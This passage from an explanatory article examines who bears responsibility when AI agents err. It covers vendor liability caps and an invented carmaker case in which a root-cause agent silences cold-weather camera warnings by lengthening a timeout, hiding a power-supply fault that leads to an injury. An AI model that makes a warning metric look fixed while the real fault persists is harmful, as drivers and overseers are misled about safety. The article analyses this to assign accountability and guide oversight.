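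Contracts also settle much of the question of who is liable for an agent's mistakes. In their standard terms, vendors of AI tools commonly tell customers to check the output, disclaim any promise that it is correct, and cap their own liability at the fees for a set period, often a year. With a one-year cap, a customer that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, even if the agent's mistake cost it $1 million. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap.

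A cap like this is defensible up to a point, because the vendor doesn't know whether its agent will repair software for a lunch menu or a payment system. But the customer should assume it will bear nearly all of the loss, and limit the agent's permissions accordingly. For the same reason, the customer may gain more from negotiating for notice before the vendor changes the model, access to the records of each run, and help with investigations than from a slightly higher cap. Without these terms, the customer has to explain failures that only the vendor has the information to investigate.

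### A frozen picture in a reversing car

In this invented case, a German carmaker receives complaints in January 2027 that the reversing camera goes dark on cold mornings. When the display gets no new picture for two seconds, it turns black and shows a warning. A root-cause agent finds thousands of these timeouts in the vehicle logs, nearly all at temperatures below freezing, and concludes that the camera is slow in the cold and the time limit is too short. Its pull request raises the limit from two seconds to six. A reviewer tests the change at room temperature and approves it, and the carmaker sends the update to 40,000 cars. Warnings fall by 90% and someone closes the ticket.

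The real fault is in the camera's power supply, which cuts out briefly when the battery is cold. When it does, the display keeps showing the last picture it received until the time limit expires. A car reversing at 5 km/h covers about 2.8 metres in two seconds and 8.3 metres in six. In February, a driver reverses while looking at a frozen picture of an empty driveway, injures a neighbour and breaks their bicycle.

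| Role | Duty before the release | Duty after the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who started the agent | Describe the problem and pass on what drivers reported | Explain the task and the instructions |
| Reviewer | Test the claimed cause, and refuse the change if a cold test is impossible | Explain what evidence was available and what was missing |
| Owner of the camera system | Decide whether the update may go out | Explain the whole failure, restore the old limit and get the power supply repaired |
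| Head of the agent platform | Set the agent's permissions and keep its records | Preserve this run and search for others that silenced a warning by relaxing a limit |
| Vehicle safety officer | Judge whether the change affects safety on the road | Inform the authorities and decide whether to recall the cars |
| Head of engineering | Provide reviewers, time and a cold chamber | Explain any shortage and correct it |
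| The carmaker | Sell and maintain a safe car | Compensate the neighbour |
| Agent vendor and model developer | Keep their contracts and warn of known weaknesses | Supply their records and correct faults in their products |

Inside the company, the owner of the camera system is accountable for the outcome as a whole, because they could have held the update back. Whether the reviewer also deserves blame depends on facts that the table can't contain. If a cold chamber was free and the reviewer skipped the test to save an afternoon, the reviewer did the job badly. If the chamber had a three-week queue and the head of engineering wanted the update out by Friday, the head of engineering has to do most of the explaining, though the owner remains accountable in both cases.

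If the car went on sale after December 8, 2026, and Germany has its new law in force, the neighbour can claim from the carmaker for the injury and the bicycle without knowing any of this. The carmaker controlled the update, so it can't argue that the car was safe when it left the factory, and it can't redirect the claim to the model developer. The Directive doesn't cover damage to the car itself. For a car sold in 2025, the lawyers would first have to argue about which law applies. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Whether four extra seconds count as substantial is open to dispute.

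The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover the car because motor vehicles have their own legislation, and the AI Act mostly leaves them to that legislation too. The vehicle rules require a manufacturer to have an approved process for managing software updates, with records of what each update changed. The safety officer should therefore be able to find out within hours which 40,000 cars have the six-second limit.

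Restoring the old limit brings back the black screen and the complaints, but it is safer because a driver who sees a black screen looks over their shoulder. This only mitigates the problem, so the owner still has to get the power supply repaired. The owner can't use the number of warnings to judge whether the repair worked, because the agent's change also reduced that number. Instead, someone has to put a car in the cold chamber, run the camera and count the missing pictures.
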